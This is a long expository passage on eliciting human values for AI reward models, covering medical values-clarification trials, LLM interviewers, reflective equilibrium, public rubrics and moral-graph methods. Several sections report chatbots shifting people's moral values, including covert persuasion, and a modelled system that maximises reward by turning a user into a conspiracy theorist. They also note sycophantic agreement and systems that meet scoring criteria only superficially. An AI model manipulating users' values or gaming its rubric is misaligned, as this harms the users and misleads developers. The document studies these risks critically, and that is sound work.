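Medical researchers have long helped people work out what they want. When the best treatment depends on what matters to the patient, a values-clarification exercise can help them choose. In some exercises, patients use rating scales or lists of pros and cons. In others, they make a series of choices much like pairwise comparisons, or have an open discussion.

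*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 such methods. The methods reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by four percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). They also reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported people feel about a decision, by 0.2 standard deviations. Both benefits are small but fairly well supported.

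The method that best matched choices to values was multicriteria decision analysis, in which patients rate how much each consideration matters and a model calculates which option fits. This is closer to a fitted reward model than to a conversation. Open discussion had mixed results. In Kennedy and colleagues' trial with 894 women who had heavy periods, discussion reduced the use of a more invasive treatment, whereas information alone did not affect treatment choices. In Epstein and colleagues' trial with 99 people who had advanced gastrointestinal cancer, discussion improved communication about future care but did not affect decisional conflict, and it increased distress.

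Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that an exercise with questions tailored to earlier answers improved the match between people's choices and their values, but didn't make them feel clearer about those values or less conflicted. An interviewer therefore shouldn't rely on participants' own sense that a conversation has settled their views.

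The medical trials are the best evidence that structured help can make people's choices more coherent. But an exercise could do this by changing the values people state, and even if a choice fits someone's values today, both could change by next week. Witteman and colleagues collected outcomes including knowledge, worry and regret, but not whether patients would make the same choice again.

### Steady answers can still be wrong

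None of the experiments described so far compared how consistent people were some days after a reflective dialogue with how consistent they were after only giving labels. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong propose a similar experiment, which would give people arguments against their judgements between rounds. For reward design, researchers would also need a group that spent the same time labelling, and at least two later rounds to separate lasting changes from wavering.

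Even if dialogue made people's answers steadier, it might not make them better. The imaginary participant in Boerstler and colleagues' second study always chose the patient who had waited longer, and considered dependants, years of life and the other features only to break ties. This rule is perfectly consistent, but it would give a kidney to someone who had waited three years and would gain no extra life from it, ahead of someone who had waited one year and would gain 25 years. If an interviewer talked Maria into the rule, her answers would become steadier but almost certainly worse.

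Two interviewers could also lead people to settle on different answers. Suppose researchers randomly assign participants to an interview that opens with waiting time or one that opens with dependants. If both groups become more consistent but end up favouring different patients, part of their views must have come from the interviews. Researchers couldn't detect this from participants' confidence, since people in choice-blindness experiments readily defended answers they had never given.

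Steadier answers can also make a reward model look better than it is. In a hypothetical study, people in a dialogue group give their usual answer 95% of the time, and their model predicts 80% of new answers. People in a labelling group give their usual answer 86% of the time, and their model predicts 76%. Guessing would score 50%. The dialogue model is more accurate, but it achieves a smaller share of the possible improvement over guessing: 30 of 45 points (67%), compared with 26 of 36 (72%) for the labelling model.

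## Whether a change of mind in conversation is correction or distortion

After an interviewer asked Maria about a patient who had waited nine years, she decided that a long wait should outweigh a small difference in expected life. If she had never thought about such patients, the conversation may have corrected an oversight. But the interviewer chose the example, and a different one might have led her to a different view. Recent experiments suggest that conversations with language models can shift people's values even when researchers tell the model not to take sides.

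### A chat that recommended nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit. One was about whether to move to another city for a better-paid job when one's partner likes the current city. After each dilemma, participants wrote their advice and answered part of a standard values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various priorities.

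The procedure differed between the groups only for the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma.

The researchers measured how much weight people gave to personal values, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. The three chat groups shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than the reading group did. This difference had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, which participants handled without a model in about six minutes.

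Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values like achievement and power. Ratings of concern for others fell only slightly, so participants seem to have given success more weight without caring much less about other people.

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on their own leanings, because earlier audits found that commercial models favour the values of Western, individualistic societies. But the chat groups also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the reading group, so part of the shift may have come from extra time to think. The researchers didn't score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed anyone's verdict.

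Even a brief shift matters for dialogue systems, because researchers often collect test labels straight after the conversation, as Blair and colleagues did. A reward model could then learn priorities that would have faded within minutes. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay.

### Chatbots told to persuade

The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who was performing badly. Participants then had a five-minute chat about each of eight of these acts. In four chats, the researchers had secretly told the chatbot to change the participant's rating. In the other four, a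 different chatbot kept to non-moral topics.

The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the acts again.

| Type of chat | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Arguing for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
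| Non-moral topics (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. The non-moral chats can't rule out this drift as the explanation for the change, because their average combines high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out.

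The stable ratings after non-moral chats show that merely talking to a chatbot doesn't change people's moral views. But an interviewer for reward design has to discuss the moral question, and those chats avoided it, so the ratings don't show that an even-handed conversation about it is harmless.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants each discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. Each group moved towards its own chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot still scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group, and 0.73 lower on thinking about consequences.

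Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments rather than just gone along with the chatbot. That may be right, although participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered some of their answers. But the researchers assigned each person a chatbot at random, and the same person could have internalised different principles from another chatbot, so a change of mind that lasts for weeks isn't necessarily a correction.

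### What GATE's check could have missed

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, similar shares of people said yes to the test cases whether GPT-4 had interviewed them or they had written their own instructions. The smallest shift this comparison could have detected depends on the number of people in each group.

The moral task compared 91 people who had been through an interview with 30 who had written instructions. Suppose that, without an interview, half of people would approve of stealing bread in a particular case. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

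√(0.5² / 30 + 0.5² / 91) ≈ 0.105.

The true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 29 percentage points, for a test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. GPT-4's questions could have raised approval from 50% to 70%, and a test of that case alone would probably not have detected the increase.

Combining all 28 test cases would help if the interviews made people more lenient or stricter overall. The researchers could then compare each person's share of yes answers. With these group sizes, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.59 standard deviations. The shifts in Rahman and colleagues' study were smaller. If GPT-4's interviews had effects as small as those, the comparison would have detected them only about 40% to 70% of the time.

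The people who wrote instructions had also spent time thinking about when stealing is acceptable. If that thinking changed their views in the same way as an interview, the two groups would look alike even though both had changed. GATE's check is therefore good evidence against a very large shift in one direction, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

The longer interviews have a similar problem. Su and colleagues acknowledge that interviewing people before showing them the dilemmas may have primed their answers.

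### How an interviewer can influence someone

An interviewer's most obvious power is choosing which considerations to raise. Every chat in Rahman and colleagues' study opened with the same message asking the model for the main considerations, so the model set the agenda before the participant had expressed any view.

Participants later used some of the model's language in their own advice. The share of words in their advice that also appeared in the model's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for their own chat than for someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. But people who borrowed more didn't shift their values more, so the borrowing may not have caused the shift.

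A chatbot's emphasis can also shift people's views, even when the facts stay the same. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 US adults discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three used the same budget facts, but one argued for cuts, one argued for increases and one was told to stay neutral. On an eight-point scale, average support for spending fell by 0.44 points after the chats arguing for cuts, rose by 0.18 after those arguing for increases and fell by 0.25 after the neutral chats. The fall after the neutral chats wasn't statistically significant, but telling a chatbot to stay neutral doesn't guarantee that it won't influence people.

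Wise and colleagues also report that some people moved away from the chatbot's position when it clashed with their politics. The evidence for this is weak. Twelve of 35 conservatives wanted more spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, but so did nine of 35 after talking to the neutral one.

An interviewer can also influence people by agreeing with them. If Maria says that years of life probably matter most, and the interviewer praises this as a thoughtful principle, she may then treat a guess as a settled view. Language models are prone to this kind of agreement, and most of the models Wu tested gave in when urged to reconsider. Rahman and colleagues scripted the opening message partly so that the models couldn't simply endorse a participant's first opinion. Comparing answers before and after a conversation would miss this influence, because it stops people from changing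 their minds.

Finally, people may want to be consistent with what they have said. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people who tailored a message to an audience later remembered its subject in a way that matched what they had written. In Rahman and colleagues' own study, participants wrote advice between the chat and the questionnaire, so they may have partly persuaded themselves.

All of these influences could affect participants in IRDA, some of whom revised their idea of respect after seeing the language model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see these revisions as a benefit of reflection, but we would also expect participants to make them if the system were leading them.

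The system's suggestions may even explain some of the variety in what people said they cared about, because the researchers identified the 12 features of respect from participants' conversations with the system. The researchers didn't give different participants opposing suggestions, so they can't separate people's own concerns from those the system introduced.

Labelling doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Blair and colleagues report that one participant in the driving study said seeing more cases had made them realise they needed to consider new factors. Whoever chooses the cases therefore also has some influence. But developers can shuffle the cases for each person, which is much easier than balancing everything an interviewer says.

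### The judgement people make now or the one they would reach

Even if researchers knew exactly how a conversation had changed Maria's mind, they would still have to decide which of her judgements the reward model should learn.

The case for using a person's first judgement is that she actually made it. Nobody has to guess what she would think under ideal conditions, and developers can't overrule her by claiming to know what she really values. But her first judgement may rest on an oversight she would want to correct, and the format of the question can also affect her answer.

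*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that people's preferences are evidence for how an AI system should behave but can't be the final standard. It suggests reflective equilibrium as one way to evaluate those preferences. Nelson Goodman described the basic idea in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) when discussing how people justify rules of reasoning. We give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion we refuse to accept, and we give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule we refuse to change.

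John Rawls applied this method to ethics and gave it its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start with their considered judgements, which are those they make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the outcome, and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of, and they continue until their principles and judgements fit together. In the "wide" version, they also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

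Suppose Maria starts with the principle that a kidney should go to whoever would gain the most years of life. This would put a newcomer ahead of someone who has waited nine years, even if the newcomer would gain only one year more than the other patient. She is surer that this is unfair than she is of the principle, so she changes the principle to give weight to long waits.

The new principle then favours a patient with a history of heavy drinking, and at first she objects. On reflection, she thinks past drinking shouldn't count, so this time she gives up the judgement and keeps the principle.

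*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the development of language models to this process. It treats preference data as a step towards considered judgements, and rounds of feedback and revision as a search for equilibrium. Ordinary labelling resembles the process less than the comparison suggests. Rawls would set aside hesitant judgements, but developers train on all the labels, including quick ones for close pairs. Reflective dialogue is closer to Rawls's method, in which firm judgements support principles that then help to decide close cases.

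A common objection to reflective equilibrium is that it may only make someone's prejudices consistent. A person who firmly believes that poor patients matter less, for example, could adjust their other views to fit. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that someone who starts from unreasonable judgements can follow the method flawlessly and still end up with unreasonable views.

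Defenders can reply that the wide version would expose this person to opposing theories and evidence. But the person's existing views affect how convincing they find these, so exposure isn't guaranteed to correct those views.

The objection is strongest if developers claim that reflection reveals what is morally right. If they only want to represent what people value, an accurate representation can include a consistent prejudice. The hospital then needs a separate rule about which considerations may affect who gets a kidney, whether it uses dialogue or labels.

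In practice, Maria may have no single equilibrium to reach. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases affected the judgements even of philosophers who had time to reflect. If Maria discussed dependants before waiting time, she might reach different views than if she discussed them in the reverse order, and both sets of views might fit together equally well. Her first judgement may be shallow, but developers can at least observe it, whereas her considered judgement could depend on who helps her reach it.

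### Systems that change the preferences they serve

The choice between earlier and later judgements becomes harder when an AI system can influence the later ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the system does. They write *R*θ for the rewards the person would assign in mental state θ.

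In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and gives it a reward of −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, however, he wants more and gives each further exposure +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, three exposures earn

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

The best policy over any period longer than two steps is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he strongly opposed becoming one at the start.

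Developers could prevent this by always using Bob's initial preferences, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when they learn those preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user with unhealthy patterns of thought and may go on encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

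A reward model fixed to Maria's first judgements could preserve an oversight, while one that follows her later judgements could reward whoever changed them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. All eight either risked unwanted influence or were so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

They also point out that the same numbers can describe a change that seems harmless. Suppose the system persuades Bob to take up running, which he dreads at first and then loves. His preferences before and after could have the same structure as in the conspiracy example, yet most people would feel differently about the influence. Comparing someone's preferences before and after a change therefore isn't enough to tell whether it was a correction, because we also need to know how the change came about.

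The same problem affects proposals that rely on people's later approval. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a series of interactions by whether the person endorses it by the preferences they hold at the end. This would catch choices that people come to regret, but it wouldn't protect Bob, who ends up happy to be a conspiracy theorist.

The interviewers in GATE and IRDA were general-purpose language models following written instructions, so their developers hadn't trained them to change anyone's views. The danger would grow if developers trained an interviewer to make its reward models as accurate as possible on labels people give after the conversation. Such training would favour interviewers that made people easier to predict, for instance by talking everyone into a simple rule such as always choosing the patient who has waited longest. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language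 Models* mentions earlier research on machine-learning systems that shift people's behaviour in this way. Testing the reward model on labels collected before the interview would remove this incentive but would also penalise an interviewer for helping people correct real oversights.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

Randomly assigning people to different interviewers, as in the earlier example about waiting time and dependants, tests for distortion most clearly when the interviewers have opposite leanings. If both groups reach the same view, the interviewers' leanings probably didn't cause it.

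ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people's values in nearly the same direction in Rahman and colleagues' study, so agreement between models from different companies could reflect a shared bias. Researchers also need to give the interviewing models opposing instructions and check that the models follow them.

Delayed retests can identify changes caused by whatever the conversation had just made prominent. But people can forget a good argument or remember a bad one, so whether a change lasts doesn't reliably show whether it was a correction or a distortion. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people for a judgement at once and again after they have seen its consequences. The second judgement can draw on new information, but survey participants will rarely see what happens to patients under the rules they favour. Developers could at least show them which patients would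 gain and which would lose.

Researchers can also tell people how the interviewer may have influenced them and ask whether they still hold their new view. Maria might learn that her interviewer mentioned waiting time six times and dependants only once. If she then wants to return to her earlier answer, developers have a good reason not to use the later one.

Her continued approval would be weaker evidence, because knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily remove it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even when researchers warned them. Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so people may be poor judges of what has influenced them.

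Separating new facts from new emphasis also helps. If an interviewer tells Maria something she didn't know about dialysis, researchers can check whether it is true and whether people change their minds when they read it without an interviewer. If the interviewer only emphasises what she already knew, reversing the emphasis should show how much it influenced her.

Some useful suggestions fall between correction and distortion. When IRDA's language model mentions garbage to Priya, it gives her no new fact, but it may remind her of something she already cares about. Researchers could test whether it does by giving people a plain list of considerations in random order and seeing whether they still pick the same ones.

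### An experiment with four groups

Suppose researchers ask 400 people which of two patients should get a kidney. Patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B, but B has been on dialysis for seven years and A for only one. At first, 40% choose B.

The researchers then divide participants at random into four groups of 100. One group talks to an interviewer who leans towards waiting time, and another talks to an interviewer who leans towards years of life. Both interviewers mention that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. The third group only reads this fact, and the fourth spends the same time labelling other pairs. Two weeks later, everyone judges the original pair again.

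The table shows four possible results, with the percentage of each group choosing B.

| Interviewer favouring waiting time | Interviewer favouring years of life | Fact only | Labels only | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 59% | 41% | The fact changed people's minds, whoever presented it |
| 60% | 22% | 42% | 41% | Each interviewer moved people towards its own leaning |
| 60% | 58% | 42% | 41% | Both interviews added something, either useful reflection or a shared bias |
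| 42% | 39% | 40% | 41% | Neither the interviews nor the fact had a lasting effect |

With 100 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce gaps of several points, so the difference between 60% and 58% is not evidence that the groups really differ. A gap of about 20 points would be hard to explain by chance.

The first result is the best evidence of correction. People learned a relevant fact, and they reached similar views even when an interviewer leaned towards the opposite view. Developers would have good reason to use the later judgements, and they could get the same benefit by adding that fact to an ordinary labelling survey.

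After the second result, the researchers could tell both interviewed groups about the experiment, show them the other interviewer's arguments and ask them to judge the pair again. Suppose the share choosing B falls from 60% to 45% in one group and rises from 22% to 38% in the other. The gap has shrunk from 38 points to seven, which suggests that most of the original gap came from each group hearing only one side. Developers should then discard the judgements people made after the one-sided interviews.

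If the gap stays at 38 points, both groups are standing by views that depend partly on random assignment. The researchers could then have new participants talk to both interviewers from the start, in random order. If people still side with whichever interviewer they heard first, there may be no settled judgement about this pair for a reward model to learn, and the hospital would need another way to decide such cases, perhaps a lottery.

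## Which method gives a specification that can be used and checked

Once developers have decided which of Maria's judgements to use, they have to turn them into a score that they can compute perhaps millions of times during training. Maria and outsiders also need a way to find mistakes in it. It is hard to meet both needs well, because a small model fitted to labels is fast but hard to read. Anyone can read a list of principles, but a language model has to interpret it for every score.

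### Labels with reasons attached

The simplest way to use people's reasons is to keep the labels and attach a reason to each. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik et al., 2026) tests this with a simulated robot that drives around obstacles to a goal. The dataset has 350 comparisons, each recording which of two clips of the robot a person preferred and which reasons they ticked, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path".

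The reward model is a neural network that predicts the reward for each step of a clip and the reasons a person would tick. Only the reward is used to train the robot. The reasons affect that training indirectly, because learning to predict them makes the network more likely to represent features like the distance to obstacles.

Nayak and colleagues also tested regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler solutions when the data fits several equally well. People compared whole clips, but the robot gets a reward at every step, so many sets of rewards could explain the same choice. Suppose a clip has four steps. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1 add up to 4, and so do rewards of 10, −8, 10 and −8. (The study also discounts later steps, which this example ignores.) The penalty for a clip is

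average of *r*ₜ² + average of (*r*ₜ₊₁ − *r*ₜ)²

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. The steady rewards get a penalty of 1 + 0 = 1, and the erratic ones get 82 + 324 = 406. Training minimises the prediction error plus a small multiple of this penalty, so it prefers the steady rewards, which give the robot much clearer guidance.

Three judges then compared the trained robots' paths without knowing which reward model was used for each. The researchers ran everything twice, once with a weight of 0.1 on the learned reward and once with 0.2, alongside a standard reward for reaching the goal.

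| Reward model trained with | Judges' preference (weight 0.1) | Judges' preference (weight 0.2) | Reached goal safely (0.1) | Reached goal safely (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 33% | 23% | 67% | 65% |
| Labels and reasons | 65% | 67% | 73% | 68% |
| Labels and regularisation | 68% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Labels, reasons and regularisation | 67% | 80% | 78% | 73% |

Reasons greatly improved the plain label model, but regularisation helped at least as much and required nothing extra from people. Adding reasons to the regularised model made no clear difference to the judges. Three judges are too few to tell 80% from 82%, but the gap between the first row and the others is large.

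The robot study shows how a poorly fitted label model can make reasons look more valuable than they are. This may also have happened in Blair and colleagues' farm study, where a network with more than 100,000 adjustable weights learned from only 30 labels. But participants in the robot study could only tick reasons from a fixed list, so it didn't test whether letting them raise something new helps.

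Developers can also use conversation to improve labels, then train on the labels alone. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) had 133 people label two items each, discuss both with a language model and then label them again. They told the model to question people's reasoning as Socrates would, without adding outside knowledge. For one item, people judged whether a sentence about a man dying at his home in London expressed that he had lived there.

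Participants changed 24% of their answers to questions like this, but only 6% of their answers about whether a product review was sarcastic. On the 21 factual items for which the researchers knew the correct answer, accuracy was 65% after the conversation, compared with 49% in an earlier study where people discussed the same items with each other. The two groups had been about equally accurate beforehand.

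The 65% figure is based on only 71 answers, so it could be off by about 11 points in either direction. No participants spent the same time rethinking their answers without the questioning, which might also have helped. About three-quarters of the changes on the factual task were from "yes" to "no", so the questioning may have just made people stricter. The researchers could check that being stricter was right on that task, but judgments about kidney patients have no known correct answers to check against.

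The method is also slow and expensive. Participants spent about 15 minutes on their two items and earned $5. Blair and colleagues' participants would have given about 30 quick labels in the time it took to get one considered label.

### Rules still need someone to apply them

A transcript keeps everything a person said, and a verbal reward model can use it without further processing. Maria can check that the transcript is accurate, but she can't tell from reading it how the language model will apply it to a new pair of patients.

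*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) argues that a constitution, meaning a list of principles for an AI system, is "not yet an executable decision rule", so a short list of rules is harder to check than it looks. Suppose Maria's rules favour patients who have waited longer, patients who would gain more years and patients with more dependants. Patient B has waited longer, while A would gain more years and has more dependants. A gets the kidney if each rule gets one vote, but B gets it if waiting time takes priority. Maria could agree with every rule and still object to the decision, so developers need to show her the resulting decisions as well as the rules.

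People's reasons for their choices can help developers write better rules. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both possible replies ask what this means. The labeller preferred the longer one and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the label might instead conclude that the labeller wanted more detail.

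Bell and colleagues used a language model to rewrite reasons like this as general principles, and an algorithm to group similar principles. They then had the language model summarise each group, and kept the summaries that best predicted the labels. They combined five of these principles with five based on people's general statements about how AI should behave. For comparison, they had a language model infer ten principles from labels alone.

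Of 51 people who compared the two lists, 41 personally preferred the combined list, which was based on reasons and general statements. The general statements probably account for most of this preference, because all 70 comments that expressed concern for safety, ethics or fairness favoured the combined list, and labellers rarely mentioned these subjects in their reasons. When 50 other people rated principles from both lists one at a time, they agreed with the principles from each list about equally.

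Labels and the reasons people give for them can miss whatever the examples don't cover. Modern chatbots rarely give vile answers, so people comparing two ordinary replies have little reason to say they object to vile ones. Developers can fill this gap by asking people directly about general principles, with or without a conversation.

### Scoring guides written by the public

A scoring guide leaves less to interpretation than a list of principles, because it breaks a judgement into items and gives each one a weight. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) treats such items as separate parts of a reward, so developers can see and adjust the weight of each one.

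OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the largest public attempt to collect guides like this. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, rated ready-made criteria and could add their own.

OpenAI first used the explanations to look for problems in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec and agreed with people about 80% of the time. OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model read people's rankings and explanations, drafted changes and kept those that improved agreement. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes, and a language model judged whether people's explanations supported them.

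After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals and set others aside. It acknowledges that it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, so people's reasons shaped the document only through OpenAI's interpretation of them.

The criteria became a separate dataset, described by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*. It covers 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. For a question about universal basic income, people wanted the chatbot to present arguments on both sides and not to hint that poorer people are lazy. They rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). A response's score is

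Σ (average rating × *n*^(1/4)) / highest possible score

where the sum covers the criteria that the response meets and *n* is the number of people who rated each one.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether younger patients should get kidneys first, and the guide has three criteria. The ratings below are invented.

| Criterion | People who rated it | Average rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
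| Gives arguments on both sides | 16 | 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Mentions the risks of long dialysis | 1 | 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Implies that older people matter less | 16 | −8 | −8 × 2 = −16 |

The highest possible score is 12 + 9 = 21. A response that gives both sides and mentions dialysis gets 21/21 = 1. One that gives both sides but implies that older people matter less gets (12 − 16)/21, or about −0.19.

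In the example, the formula oddly gives one person's suggestion three-quarters as much weight as a criterion that 16 people rated fairly highly. In the real study, only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, so a few enthusiastic writers could have had a lot of influence. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of each guide, usually with four compatible, equally weighted criteria.

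In a test of the guides, 982 people ranked responses to a sample of 140 requests. Each request had three responses: the crowd's original favourite and two rewrites of it. People preferred the response that the guides scored higher a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The guides did better at predicting the crowd's average ranking. The full guides matched 75% of its pairwise orderings, and the short ones matched 76%. The average is easier to predict than individual preferences. If 65% of people prefer A to B, a guide that favours A matches the crowd's ordering but is wrong about the other 35%.

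The guides may do less well on ordinary responses. One of the two rewrites was designed to meet more of the criteria, so the test partly measured whether people liked such rewrites. On the four original responses to each request, the full guides matched 61% of the crowd's orderings and the short ones 58%. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the figures from the two tests are hard to compare because the tests used different sets of responses. They also didn't train a reward model on the rankings alone, so we don't know whether such a model would have predicted people's choices better.

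The guides are much easier to correct than a model fitted to labels. Someone who thinks a criterion is biased can delete it and see which scores change. But each guide applies to only one request, whereas a reward model fitted to labels can score responses to requests nobody has labelled. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that a system trained on these scores might learn to meet the criteria superficially, for example with long answers that read like checklists.

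### From an interview to a map of values

Moral Graph Elicitation is meant to produce one map of values for a whole population. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested it on 500 people chosen to represent the US by age, sex and politics. Each participant first picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. GPT-4 then asked what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to.

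GPT-4 turned the conversation into a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Inspiring Discipline", for example, lists role models who show discipline and the sense of achievement that comes from it. Participants could ask for changes. If the new card closely matched an existing one, the system showed the participant the existing card and asked whether it represented them.

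To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, for instance from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most said yes, the system drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the kind of situation where it applies. The final map had 85 values and 100 arrows.

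The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other values that rank highly. Suppose people think that *Y* is wiser than both *W* and *X*, and that *Z* is wiser than *Y*. With PageRank's usual settings, the scores are in these proportions:

*W* = 1, *X* = 1

*Y* = 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7

*Z* = 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3

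*Z* ranks first because it beat *Y*, even though *Y* has more arrows leading to it. This ranking assumes that anything wiser than *Y* is also wiser than *W* and *X*, which is plausible in some cases but not guaranteed.

Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for future work. They suggest identifying the type of situation in a conversation, looking up the highest-ranked value for that situation, and having people or a language model rate how well each response follows that value. Those ratings could serve as a reward.

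### Feeling represented is not the same as being predictable

After the process, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Participants also saw where their value had ended up on the map, and 89% thought its position was fair. These results matter for public acceptance. People also rated the process higher than a more conventional one in which participants vote on each other's suggested rules.

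But neither figure measures accuracy. To measure that, researchers would have to use a participant's card to predict which of two chatbot responses that person prefers, then check the prediction. A card could be so agreeable that nearly everyone feels it represents them, and researchers would then learn little from it about how those people differ.

When participants in the study chose which values were wise for their request, they picked 38.2% of the cards written for that request and 38.3% of the cards written for the other requests. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are so broad that they apply equally to a question about abortion and one about homework.

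One published transcript shows how a card can misrepresent someone. A Christian participant discussed how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. Under the resulting card, the chatbot would help users "adhere to their religious beliefs". The participant accepted this for Christians but objected to encouraging other faiths. GPT-4 replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the project's purpose was to build a shared map. The participant then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but GPT-4 ended the conversation without adding that condition. A reward based on the card would favour a response that encouraged a Muslim user's faith, which the participant had twice opposed.

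The participant could read the card and spot the mistake, which is an advantage over a reward model fitted to labels. But this only helps if the system acts on the participant's correction.

GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could let the model's biases into the map. Researchers could test for this bias by showing half of the participants a story in which someone moves in the opposite direction.

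### Steering by a questionnaire

A questionnaire takes less effort to record someone's values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had 959 people rate how similar they were to 57 described people. The answers give each person a score on each of 19 values, such as tradition and achievement. The researchers chose 152 very different profiles and tested whether a language model's advice could reflect them.

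For each request, a language model rates every value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1). The system multiplies this rating by how much the person prioritises the value compared with their own average. Suppose Maria scores 1.2 for caring, 0.8 for tradition and −0.6 for achievement. If caring is partly relevant and the other two are central, the results are 0.6 for caring, 0.8 for tradition and −0.6 for achievement. The system would then prompt the model to emphasise tradition and caring, and to play down achievement.

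Another language model rated the values expressed in each response. The researchers compared its ratings with the person's priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 0.29 |
| Only the relevant values in the prompt | 0.37 |
| Relevant values in the prompt, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 |

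Choosing the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile, but human readers noticed only a small change. When 51 people rated responses on a scale from 1 to 6, the targeted values scored 0.19 points higher when the prompt listed only the relevant values than when there was no personalisation. The raters didn't rate responses from the strongest method.

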